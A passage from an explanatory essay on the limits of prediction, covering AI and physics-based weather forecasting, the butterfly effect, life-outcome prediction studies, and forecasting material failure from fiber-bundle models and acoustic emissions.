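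Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. To find the best starting state for the first of March, the method needs to know the weather for the rest of March. A pinball player with a film of the ball's path could likewise work out afterward which launch would have produced it. Vonich and Hakim describe their result as proof that such starting states exist, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in real time. Their own figures suggest that this would be hard. When they added the average adjustment to every starting state, which requires no knowledge of what comes next, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent. The remaining adjustments depended on the day, and those for temperature and wind bore little resemblance to the ones needed a few days later. Without hindsight, AI weather models perform very well up to about 15 days, according to Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues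 (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*

Because the method adjusts the starting state in hindsight, it can also hide errors in the model. If GraphCast moves storms east too slowly, starting them farther east than they really were will improve the forecast. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. After four days, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent. A more accurate starting state should help any good model, so Pangu-Weather's improvement suggests that the adjustments corrected some real errors in the original state. Much of the additional improvement in GraphCast probably came from compensating for its own flaws.

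The two figures don't give an exact split. Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two snapshots and has no input for vertical wind, so it couldn't use all of the adjustments. It may also share some of GraphCast's flaws, in which case the 21 percent is too high. The larger sample reversed the conclusion of an earlier study by Vonich and Hakim, which had found similar gains in both models for a single heat wave in 2021 and suggested that model error hardly mattered.

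Another difficulty is GraphCast's coarse grid. The version in these experiments has boxes one degree wide, or about 110 kilometers at the equator, so a whole thunderstorm fits inside one. The model leaves out the small features that Lorenz's argument depends on, and AI weather models also lack the rapid growth of small errors seen in physics-based ones. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, where thunderstorms were affecting the large weather systems throughout. If a model without thunderstorms can follow those systems for a month, small features may affect large ones only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support for this. They simulated two winter storms, found that the initial uncertainty was greatest at the largest scales, and concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts.

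Vonich and Hakim's reply is weaker because they used later weather to adjust the starting state. That weather already included any effects of thunderstorms on the large systems, so their adjustments could compensate for those effects in advance. The experiment shows that a coarse model can follow a month of real weather from a plausible starting state, but not that better observations would have identified that state. It therefore weakens the case for a two-week limit without overturning it.

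### Fifty forecasts instead of one

Forecasters can still find out how far ahead to trust a particular forecast. Palmer shows that in Lorenz's 1963 model, a small ring of possible starting states hardly spreads if it begins in one place, but soon stretches so far from another that nobody can tell which way the fluid will circulate. The average forecast horizon for daily weather may be about two weeks, but it is longer on some days and shorter on others.

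Weather services estimate a forecast's uncertainty with ensembles, typically of 50 forecasts. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures the uncertainty as the root-mean-square distance of the forecasts from their average. Forecasters can trust a prediction of where a storm will be in six days more if all 50 forecasts put it in nearly the same place than if they scatter it across an ocean. Averaging the forecasts also cancels some of their random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that ensembles have some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

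Ensembles give probabilities that people can act on. If 15 of the 50 members predict a flood, the simplest estimate of its chance is 30 percent. Suppose sending supplies early costs an aid agency $1 million and would save $5 million if the flood came. Sending them is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 20 percent. Palmer reports that relief agencies used to wait for a disaster because single forecasts were too unreliable, but now choose such thresholds in advance and send food, medicine and shelter before the event.

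An ensemble can miss error in the model itself. Some of this error comes from processes too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation, which models traditionally represented with fixed formulas. Since 1999 forecasters have added random variation to these formulas, so that the ensemble's spread reflects some uncertainty about the model as well as about the initial condition.

The state of the atmosphere also affects forecasts beyond two weeks. *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts* (Berner, Jaye and colleagues, 2026) describes occasional "windows of opportunity" in which skillful forecasts are possible several weeks ahead. Forecasts for those ranges usually predict an average rather than the weather on a particular day.

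### Why climate averages outlast the daily forecast

In a 1972 talk, Lorenz proposed that, over the years, butterflies neither increase nor decrease the number of tornadoes and at most change the order in which the tornadoes occur. If so, small disturbances can ruin a forecast of next month's tornadoes without affecting a forecast of how many a typical decade will bring. Climate consists of such long-run statistics. Similarly, turning up the heat under a pan of simmering water reliably produces more bubbles, even though nobody can predict where the next one will form.

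Some averages are predictable because parts of the climate system change slowly. Sea-surface temperatures influence the weather but usually change more slowly, so a forecaster who knows that an ocean is unusually warm may be able to tell whether the coming season is likely to be wetter than normal. The ECMWF, Europe's center for medium-range forecasting, has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and it reports skill well beyond two weeks for suitably chosen quantities. These forecasts still depend on initial conditions, mostly the state of the ocean.

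Unlike weather forecasts, projections of climate change don't require predicting the weather on any particular day, so the rapid growth of small errors doesn't prevent them. Lorenz's 1975 paper used the example of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Researchers can simulate many years of weather with the present concentration and many more with twice as much, and then compare the averages. To forecast the climate of the coming century, however, someone must also forecast the carbon dioxide, which depends on what people decide to burn.

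Averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. The climate might also stay in one pattern for a long time and then switch to another without any outside cause, in which case even a long record would be a poor guide to what came next. Lorenz did think it almost certain that the next ice age would not have begun a century later.

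Model error can also affect climate projections. According to Palmer, many climate models still represent clouds and other small processes with fixed formulas, which contributes to long-term errors that are sometimes substantial.

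## When more detailed data make a forecast no better, or worse

A theorem shows that measuring a system in finer detail cannot make it less predictable for a forecaster who has the right model and doesn't disturb the system. Some results seem to suggest otherwise. Vonich and Hakim, for example, used an AI model too coarse to represent a single thunderstorm to follow a month of weather in hindsight. Other weather researchers have added detail to a neural network's training data and got forecasts about seven times worse, and sociologists with thousands of facts about each family have barely beaten a formula that uses four. The last two results don't contradict the theorem, because neither group had the right model.

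### Why information can't hurt on average

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If an outcome *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Suppose a forecaster takes a reading *Y* before the outcome occurs. Each possible reading leads to new probabilities for *X*, which have their own entropy. The conditional entropy H(*X*|*Y*) is the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each reading occurs. The theorem states that

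H(*X*|*Y*) ≤ H(*X*)

The two sides are equal only if the reading and the outcome are independent. For a yes-or-no outcome, the graph of entropy against probability is an arch, zero at both ends and highest at one half. The forecaster's original probability is the weighted average of the probabilities after each possible reading. On an arch, the height at the average point is at least the average height of the points, so the readings can't raise the entropy on average.

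A single reading can still raise the entropy. Suppose 1 machine in 100 will break down this year, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits per machine. A test flags every machine that will break down, but also 1 in 99 of those that won't. Out of 10,000 machines, it flags the 100 that will break down and 100 of the 9,900 that won't. A flagged machine therefore has a 50% chance of breaking down, and its entropy rises to 1 bit. The other 9,800 machines are certain not to break down, so their entropy falls to 0. The average over all readings is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 bits, a quarter of the original figure.

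The same rule holds for squared error. Forecasting a 1 percent chance of breakdown for every machine gives an average squared error of 0.0099. Forecasting 50 percent for flagged machines and zero for the rest lowers it to 0.005. But an inspector who wrongly believes that the test never gives false alarms will forecast that all 200 flagged machines are certain to break down. This forecast is completely wrong for 100 of them, so the average squared error is 0.01, slightly worse than the 0.0099 without the test.

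Extra data would never worsen the forecasts of an inspector with the right model, because anyone who knows how a reading relates to the outcome can give it the right weight, including none. When extra data do make a forecast worse, the forecaster has misused them, or collecting them has changed the system. Sometimes the forecast only seems worse because the forecaster has started to answer a harder question.

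### A finer question has more to predict

Predicting tomorrow's temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree is harder than predicting it to the nearest degree. The extra digit adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty. The weather is no less predictable when the temperature is reported more finely, and a forecaster can still round the answer to the nearest degree.

For a system that keeps moving, the entropy per unit time at resolution ε, written *h*(ε), is roughly the number of new bits per second an observer needs to follow the system's path to within a distance ε. Pierre Gaspard and Xiao-Jing Wang used it in 1993 to compare random motion with chaos.

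A pollen grain jostled by water molecules follows a random walk, so its typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. If the grain takes about a second to move 10 micrometers along a line, it takes about a hundredth of a second to move 1 micrometer. *An exit-time approach to ε-entropy* describes a method that records each moment when a signal has moved a set distance. Each time, the grain is equally likely to have moved left or right, so recording the directions alone takes about 1 bit per second at a resolution of 10 micrometers, but 100 bits per second at 1 micrometer. In general, the information rate *h*(ε) grows as 1/ε² as the resolution ε becomes finer, and for an ideal random walk it grows without limit.

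In simple chaos, the entropy levels off as precision increases. Lorenz's number-doubling rule from 1963 also doubles any error at each step. To keep the same precision, whether a hundredth or a billionth, an observer needs one more binary digit of the starting number for each step. The entropy therefore stays at 1 bit per step, which is the rule's Lyapunov exponent in bits.

It is hard to tell from data alone which case applies. According to *Chaos or Noise*, the leveling-off appears only at resolutions finer than some scale that depends on the system. *Brownian motion and diffusion* notes that experiments cover a limited range of scales, and that a random model and a deterministic one can both describe the pollen grain's motion. A forecaster who finds more surprises with each better instrument can't conclude that this will continue forever. In turbulence, for example, the inverse-square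 law for error growth stops holding at the scale of the smallest eddies.

Tracking the grain more finely does not make the original forecast worse. Someone who tracks it to within 1 micrometer faces a hundred times as many surprises per second, but can still predict its position to within 10 micrometers at least as well as before.

### Training a network on the small scales

The clearest case of extra detail harming a forecast of the same quantity comes from AI weather models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a much simpler system that Lorenz devised in 1996. Its 8 large, slow variables are arranged in a ring and represent large weather patterns. Each is linked to 32 small variables that change about ten times faster and represent processes such as clouds. The equations are known exactly, so the researchers could generate as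 much perfect data as they liked.

They trained neural networks of identical design on nine million examples each. Some networks received only the 8 large variables, while others received all 264. Each network predicted ahead by 1, 5 or 10 times the short time step used to solve the equations. To forecast further, it used its own output as its next input. They then compared the networks' forecasts of the large variables.

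In forecasts 4.5 days ahead, the network with the most complete data (all 264 variables at the shortest time step) did about seven times worse than the network with only the large variables at the longest time step. A "day" here is set by matching the system's error growth to that of real weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the coarse-graining of the training data, which leaves out the small variables. In the full system, errors in those variables grow quickly and spread to the large ones. A network trained without the small variables can still learn their average effect on the large ones, much as a bus company can learn that Friday traffic adds ten minutes to a journey without tracking each car. Because the network doesn't track the small variables, errors in them can't spread through its forecast.

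The measured error growth supports this account. The last column of the table shows how long a tiny error takes to double at each growth rate.

| Network or system | Error after one step | Doubling time of a tiny error |
|---|---|---|
| Large variables only, shortest step | 0.0056 | 27 hours |
| Large variables only, longest step | 0.048 | 30 hours |
| All variables, shortest step | 0.038 | 3.1 hours |
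| The equations themselves | none | 3.8 hours |

The network with complete data reproduced the true system's instability fairly well. The networks with only the large variables behaved like a more stable system, in which errors grew about one-eighth as fast.

Networks trained on coarse data can also predict backward in time. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forward, so when a computer runs the equations backward, those differences grow explosively and the calculation fails. But a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on real weather data at a resolution of about 100 kilometers predicted backward with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forward. In the simpler system, backward prediction failed once the network had complete data, just as it fails with the equations. This is further evidence that removing the small scales leaves a smoother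 system for the network to learn.

Coarse-graining may also help to explain why AI weather models work so well. Some researchers had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past records alone. By one estimate, a method that searches the past for a day closely resembling today would need 10³⁰ years of records. Modern neural networks need only about 40 years. Coarse-graining is probably only part of the reason, since neural networks also generalize from past weather much better than a search for matching days can.

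### More detail or more steps?

The second test used Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network for as much of a forecast as possible and the others to fill in the remaining hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each network repeatedly on its own output. They counted a forecast as skillful while the pattern of its departures from normal had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed pattern. The 24-hour network stayed skillful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Tiny differences in the starting state also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, and the smallest grew fastest, somewhat as they do in physics-based models.

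A simpler explanation for the drop in skill is that every step adds some model error, and the 1-hour network takes more steps. It takes 48 to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour network takes 9 to forecast nine days ahead. The networks were trained to make one accurate step, so their training did not penalize small errors that build up over dozens of steps.

In the simpler system, the number of steps matters much less. For networks with only the large variables, one long step produced a typical error of 0.048. Ten short steps cover the same time with an error of 0.0056 each, which would add up to 0.056 if all the errors were in the same direction and about 0.018 if they were independent. Taking more steps therefore need not reduce accuracy much. It also hardly changed how fast errors grew, whereas adding the small variables made them grow much faster, so the content of the data determined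 the growth rate in this system.

The forecasts were worse partly because errors grew fast, but also because the network with complete data learned less well. After a single short step, before errors had time to grow, it was already nearly seven times less accurate about the large variables than the network without the small ones. The ratio was about six for the longer steps. The data can't have been the limit, because the network with complete data received everything the other one did and could have matched its first step by ignoring the small variables. It learned less well because it was no larger than the other network but had to predict 264 variables, and the 8 large ones made up only 3 percent of its task.

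The results for Pangu-Weather are less clear, because shortening the time step also increases the number of steps. Some of the 1-hour network's behavior is unphysical. It can become unstable near the poles, and at the smallest scales its forecasts grow further apart than real weather patterns could be. Early on, the differences between its forecasts don't reliably grow fastest where rain is falling, as they do in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the network reproduces the real butterfly effect, and they say separating learned behavior from instability will take more work. A cleaner test would keep the time step fixed and vary the spatial detail. The standard weather record is too coarse for that, so they propose using data from high-resolution global simulations.

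More detailed data can make a trained network's forecasts worse, but the experiments don't show that the detail makes the large-scale weather harder to predict. Someone who knew the equations would forecast better with the small-scale variables than without them. It can still be sensible to leave out the small scales when learning the rules from data.

### What the missing detail costs

A model that leaves out the small scales can overstate how far ahead forecasts are possible. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started several Pangu-Weather forecasts from almost identical states. The differences between the forecasts grew slowly, unlike those in standard weather models. According to a summary from LMU Munich, the AI model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

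Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, extended the test to several AI models and found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny errors showed no sign of faster growth, and there was no sign of a fundamental limit on prediction. In others, errors grew quickly at first and there was a limit, but both results came only from numerical noise, such as rounding in the computer's calculations. In physics-based simulations, by contrast, Selz and Craig report that tiny disturbances in areas of rising, raining air affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

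Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI models designed to produce a range of forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four AI models, the differences between forecasts shifted toward larger scales over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues conclude that even these models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

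The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It comes from one five-day period in June 2021. For features about 400 kilometers across, three of the AI models started with forecasts that already differed about as much as they could, so no early growth in the differences could be observed. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, started with much smaller differences, and they shrank for the first few hours. Features of that size are close to the smallest that NeuralGCM can represent.

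This flaw does little harm to everyday forecasts at present. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, explains that errors in measuring the atmosphere are still large enough to make the butterfly effect negligible by comparison. The flaw matters more for questions about the ultimate limit on prediction, such as the one Vonich and Hakim raised. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing detail helps explain why AI models forecast unprecedented extremes poorly, but they don't test this.

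### When measuring changes the outcome

Measuring something can change the outcome being forecast. A weather balloon has almost no effect on the weather, but opening the oven to check on a soufflé can make it collapse. The theorem compares two states of knowledge about the same outcome, so its guarantee doesn't apply when the measurement changes that outcome. Publishing information can also change what people do. For example, a download count can change which songs they choose, and a forecast can change the event it predicts.

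Researchers who keep their data private can largely avoid this problem. Even then, detailed records of people's lives have been surprisingly little help in predicting what happens to any one person.

### Thousands of facts about a family

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The organizers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to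 predict them for the other half.

The organizers scored each entry with *R*², the skill measure defined earlier, using the average outcome as the baseline. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only somewhat better than a simple model, which itself beat many of the teams. That model used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

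The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. So a cleverer method alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

A forecast with a low *R*² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6 percent of the families with known outcomes had been evicted, compared with 21 percent who had experienced a layoff, which makes the *R*² scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model separates the tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 24 percent from the rest, whose risk is 4 percent. Its *R*² is only about 0.06, but the sixfold difference in risk could help a charity decide whom to contact first.

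### Where the errors came from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction *f*(*X*) into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y*|*X*])²]

Here *X* is everything recorded about a person and *Y* is the outcome. The first part is the *irreducible error*, which exists because people with identical records still have different outcomes. The rest is the *learning error*, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with those records.

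Adding a variable never raises the irreducible error, but it can raise the learning error. In ordinary linear regression, each useless variable raises the expected error on new cases by roughly 1/*n* of the unexplained variance, where *n* is the number of training cases. With the Challenge's 2,121 training families, 200 useless variables would raise the error by about a tenth, enough to cancel the gain from an *R*² of 0.05. Machine-learning methods limit the damage by shrinking the variables' estimated effects or discarding variables, but they may discard useful ones too. Even a model with 1,000 variables would have 500,500 quantities to estimate if it also included every pairing of them.

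Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to see what the data had missed. They chose many whose children's grades the best algorithm had badly mispredicted. Some of the causes the families described came after the last survey the algorithm could use. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles attended school online. In a term when he studied in the basement and often played video games, his grades averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, instead of the predicted 3.15.

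Other causes were already present but missing from the data. An elderly neighbor got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was caught up in illegal activities, and Lola did much better than predicted. A girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but the two physically fought and her mother sometimes threw her out.

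These stories are plausible explanations after the fact, but a different child might have coped with the same events. The interviews don't show how much of the total error was irreducible. They suggest that no short list of extra questions would have fixed the predictions, since the predictions failed for a different reason in almost every family.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Challenge had just chosen six difficult outcomes. It used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes, the predictions were no better than guessing the average. For a typical outcome, the selected model's *R*² was only 0.01 higher than that of a formula with a single variable.

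Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to be stable, so an earlier measurement provides most of the information needed to predict them. For height, Cantrell and colleagues found that sex and height at age 9 predicted almost as well as the best model. Scales that combine several answers were also more predictable than single answers (median 0.06, compared with 0.02). This fits the earlier point about coarse questions, because averaging several answers cancels some of the noise in each.

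### Four million people against a thousand

Complete population records let researchers check whether having too few cases is the main obstacle to prediction. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers, with about four million people in the training data and records of income, education, housing and family ties going back to 1995. Others used a survey that had known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data but asked them whether they intended to have children.

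The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. The best register model scored 0.59 out of a possible 1, and the best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflated the survey model's score, but it still scored 0.63 after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model again had the larger error.

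The registers' size helped up to a point. The register model scored only 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, but adding cases beyond about 100,000 people improved it very little. A transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) and a language model adapted to the register data both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Answers to the question about intentions, which reflect knowledge of people's own plans that their tax records don't contain, were enough on their own for a score of 0.64 on the unadjusted survey data.

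Adding the right kind of information can therefore help more than adding cases. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey model as an extra variable, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both survey and register data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

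Sivak and colleagues estimated the limit on predicting births by simulating people whose age, partnership and intentions were known exactly, leaving only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. The best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure, and the real models scored well below that. Health records and genetic data, which the contestants didn't have, might close some of the gap. But the simulation assumed that everyone who wanted a child started trying immediately and never changed their mind or lost their partner, so the true maximum is probably lower.

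## Breaking materials: how internal flaws both hide and reveal a coming failure

Records of people's lives often miss the one circumstance that decides an outcome. Similarly, two ceramic rods from one batch can look identical but break at quite different loads, because each breaks at its worst flaw, which is hidden. Yet flaws can also make failure easier to forecast, because a material with many weak spots tends to crack a little at a time before it breaks, and sensors can detect the cracking.

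### The worst flaw decides

*Statistics of Fracture* (Roylance, 2001) lists the strengths of 30 samples of one graphite and epoxy composite, all at room temperature. The strongest sample withstood 26 percent more stress (force per unit of area) than the weakest. Larger pieces tend to be weaker than smaller ones because they are more likely to contain a serious flaw.

Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, explains this with a chain, which fails as soon as any one link fails. If each link has a 1 percent chance of breaking under some load, a chain of 100 links survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A solid object resembles a chain because it consists of many small regions, any of which may hold the fatal flaw. With the object's volume included, Weibull's formula for the probability that it survives a stress σ is

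*P* = exp[−(*V*/*V*₀)(σ/σ₀)ᵐ]

Here *V* is the volume, *V*₀ is a reference volume, and σ₀ is the stress that 37 percent of samples of the reference volume survive. The exponent *m*, the *Weibull modulus*, is higher for materials whose samples vary less in strength. Roylance gives values of about 10 for ceramics and 100 for steels.

The stress that a piece survives with a given probability is proportional to *V* to the power −1/*m*. With a modulus of 10, a piece with ten times the volume is about a fifth weaker, because its typical strength is multiplied by 10 to the power −0.1, or 0.79. With a modulus of 100, it is only 2 percent weaker. The modulus also determines how much strength varies among pieces of the same size. The formula implies that the strongest twentieth of a batch of ceramic rods are at least 50 percent stronger than the weakest twentieth, while for steel the difference is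 about 4 percent.

Weibull defended the formula as the simplest function that met the mathematical requirements and often fitted the data. He didn't derive it from the physics of cracks, and he thought it hopeless to expect a theoretical basis for the strengths of real materials. Roylance warns that such a formula may fit small laboratory samples well but fail to describe a bridge or an airplane.

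Better measurement helps more here than in pinball, although the hard part is finding the worst crack to measure. In the standard theory of fracture, a crack concentrates stress in proportion to the square root of its length. An inspector who finds the worst crack but misjudges its length by 10 percent is therefore wrong about the strength by only about 5 percent.

### A bundle of fibers

A material can survive one bad flaw if the rest of it can take over the flawed part's share of the load. The simplest model of this is the *fiber bundle*, in which many parallel fibers, each with its own breaking strength, share a load equally. When one breaks, the others take up its load. *An Introduction to Breakdown Phenomena in Disordered Systems* compares the bundle to an elevator rope and credits Peirce with introducing the model in 1926 and Daniels with working it out in more detail in 1945.

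In *Failure properties of loaded fiber bundles having a lower cutoff*, Pradhan and Hansen solve the case in which fiber strengths are spread evenly from a lowest value *a* up to 1. With 1,000 fibers and an *a* of 0.3, each fiber is 0.0007 stronger than the next weakest. When the load on each fiber reaches 0.3, the weakest breaks, and each of the others takes on an extra 0.0003. That isn't enough to break the next fiber, so the bundle holds until the load increases.

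Now suppose *a* is 0.6. Successive fibers differ in strength by only 0.0004, but when the weakest breaks, the 0.6 it was carrying shifts to the others and adds 0.0006 to the load on each. That is enough to break the next fiber, and the breaks continue until the whole bundle fails. A standing ovation can spread in the same way through an audience whose members need nearly the same encouragement to stand.

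The dividing line is at one half. Once every fiber weaker than *x* has broken, a fraction (1 − *x*)/(1 − *a*) of the bundle remains. If each remaining fiber carries a load *x*, the total load per original fiber is

*L*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *a*)

This rises until *x* reaches one half and then falls. If *a* is below one half, the bundle can bear an increasing load while its weaker fibers break, up to a maximum of 1/[4(1 − *a*)]. If *a* is one half or more, the bundle is at or past the peak when the weakest fiber breaks, so the first break destroys it.

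| Weakest strength *a* (load at first break) | Load at collapse | Fibers already broken at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 29% |
| 0.45 | 0.455 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | none |

Removing the weak fibers makes the bundle stronger but leaves less warning before it collapses. With *a* at 0.3, someone slowly increasing the load would hear the first fiber snap at 84 percent of the collapse load. With *a* at 0.45, the first snap would come at 99 percent.

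The breaks also come in larger bursts as collapse approaches. Real fiber strengths are scattered at random instead of evenly spaced, so one break sometimes triggers others even in a bundle that holds. When the load on each fiber is *x*, a single break directly triggers *x*/(1 − *x*) others on average, and the whole burst averages (1 − *x*)/(1 − 2*x*) fibers. That is 1.75 fibers at a load of 0.3, 5.5 at 0.45 and 25.5 at 0.49.

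Andersen, Sornette and Leung had earlier reported the same division between sudden and gradual failure in *Tri-critical behavior in rupture induced by disorder*. When fiber strengths are evenly spread, their condition for sudden failure amounts to requiring that the strongest fiber be no more than twice as strong as the weakest. The threshold depends on how the strengths are distributed. In a second case that Pradhan and Hansen solve, where strong fibers are more common than weak ones, *a* has to reach about 0.58 before the first break is fatal.

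A sharp threshold may not exist in solids where a crack raises the stress far away. Sornette and Andersen, in *Scaling with respect to disorder in time-to-failure*, simulated such a solid as a network of electrical fuses that overheat and burn out. Even slight differences between the fuses produced some warning, but the length of the warning period was proportional to the size of the differences, so it would be too short to use in a nearly uniform material.

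### Turning the warning into a date

A *precursor* is a measurable change that warns of an abrupt event. In a material under load, the most useful precursors are often *acoustic emissions*, the tiny pulses of sound that cracks give off as they form. The *failure forecast method* uses the rate of such events to estimate when the material will break. *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (2025) traces the method to a relation that Voight proposed in 1988 for volcanic eruptions and others have since applied to landslides and to rockbursts in mines. *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers* (2026) also cites a 1985 method by Fukuzono, which uses the inverse of the speed of a rain-soaked slope.

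Voight's relation links the acceleration of a signal to its present rate, *R*:

d*R*/d*t* = *A* *R*^α

In the simplest case α is 2, and the solution is

1/*R* = *A*(*t*_c − *t*)

where *t*_c is the time of failure. The inverse of the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at failure. Suppose a sensor on a cliff counts 10 cracking sounds an hour at noon on Monday and 20 an hour at noon on Tuesday. The inverse rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, so it will reach zero at noon on Wednesday. By midnight on Tuesday the sensor should be counting 40 an hour.

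Such a forecast is rough at first. A sensor that should count 20 sounds will often count 16 or 24 by chance, which would move the forecast to early Thursday or early Wednesday. The forecast becomes more precise as failure approaches, because the counts get larger and the remaining time gets shorter.

The straight line can also be the wrong shape. More generally, the rate grows as 1/(*t*_c − *t*)^*p*, and the line is straight only if *p* is 1. In the fiber bundle with a wide spread of strengths and a steadily rising load, Andersen and colleagues' result gives a *p* of one half. A forecaster who extended a straight line from the latest readings would predict twice as much time as actually remained. If the rate grows exponentially, it never becomes infinite, so the curve gives no date.

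### Testing the idea on tanks, glass and rock

Mogi's *Study of Elastic Shocks Caused by the Fracture of Heterogeneous Materials* (1962) compared the small shocks in breaking materials with earthquakes. According to Sornette's *Predictability of catastrophic events*, Mogi noticed that more heterogeneous materials give more warning before they break. A dirty, deteriorated material may break predictably, while a perfect crystal breaks without warning.

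Sornette and colleagues applied this to the pressure tanks of Europe's Ariane 4 and 5 rockets, which contain strong fibers set in a softer material. They raised the stress in each tank at a constant rate, recorded its acoustic emissions, and fitted an accelerating curve with oscillations that get faster as failure approaches. In about 50 tanks, recordings that stopped 20 percent below the breaking stress were enough to predict that stress to within a few percent. Sornette reports that the manufacturer made the method a routine check. Conditions were favorable, though, because the tanks were similar and the engineers controlled the load.

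In 2015, Jérémie Vasseur and colleagues ran the clearest test of Mogi's observation, using samples that differed mainly in their heterogeneity. They made the samples by heating glass beads until the beads fused into cylinders. Longer heating closed more of the pores between the beads, so the samples ranged from almost solid glass to nearly half gas. The researchers squeezed each cylinder at a steady rate until it broke. They then fitted an accelerating curve to the acoustic emissions from the first 90 percent of the test and compared the failure time it predicted with the actual one.

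In *Does an inter-flaw length control the accuracy of rupture forecasting* (2017), Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues combined these results with tests on sandstone, limestone and volcanic rock. Where the curve suits the material, random error in such a forecast is typically about 6 percent, and the forecasts for the most porous samples were about that accurate. For less porous samples, the forecast failure time was increasingly late, and at 3 percent porosity it was as much as twice the true time. These errors are dangerous because the sample breaks well before the forecast time.

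Vasseur and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between pores. Cracks grow outward from the pores as the pressure rises. If the pores are close together, short cracks can link them one by one, and the rate of cracking climbs smoothly until the sample fails. If they are far apart, a crack must cross a long stretch of solid material, and it does so late and very fast. The distance between pores predicted the size of the error well enough that the researchers could correct for it.

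The correction still needs an independent test, because the researchers checked it on the same samples they derived it from. They could also use exactly the first 90 percent of each record because they knew when the sample had failed. Someone watching a cliff doesn't know whether 90 percent or 50 percent of the time before failure has passed. The researchers describe such forecasts in hindsight as a necessary but insufficient test.

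### Too little disorder and too much

None of these samples was disordered enough for the warning to disappear again, but simulations suggest this can happen. In *Record statistics of bursts signals the onset of acceleration towards failure*, Kádár, Pál and Kun (2020) simulated fiber bundles in which most fibers are weak and a few are very strong. They varied the disorder partly by changing the upper limit on a fiber's strength.

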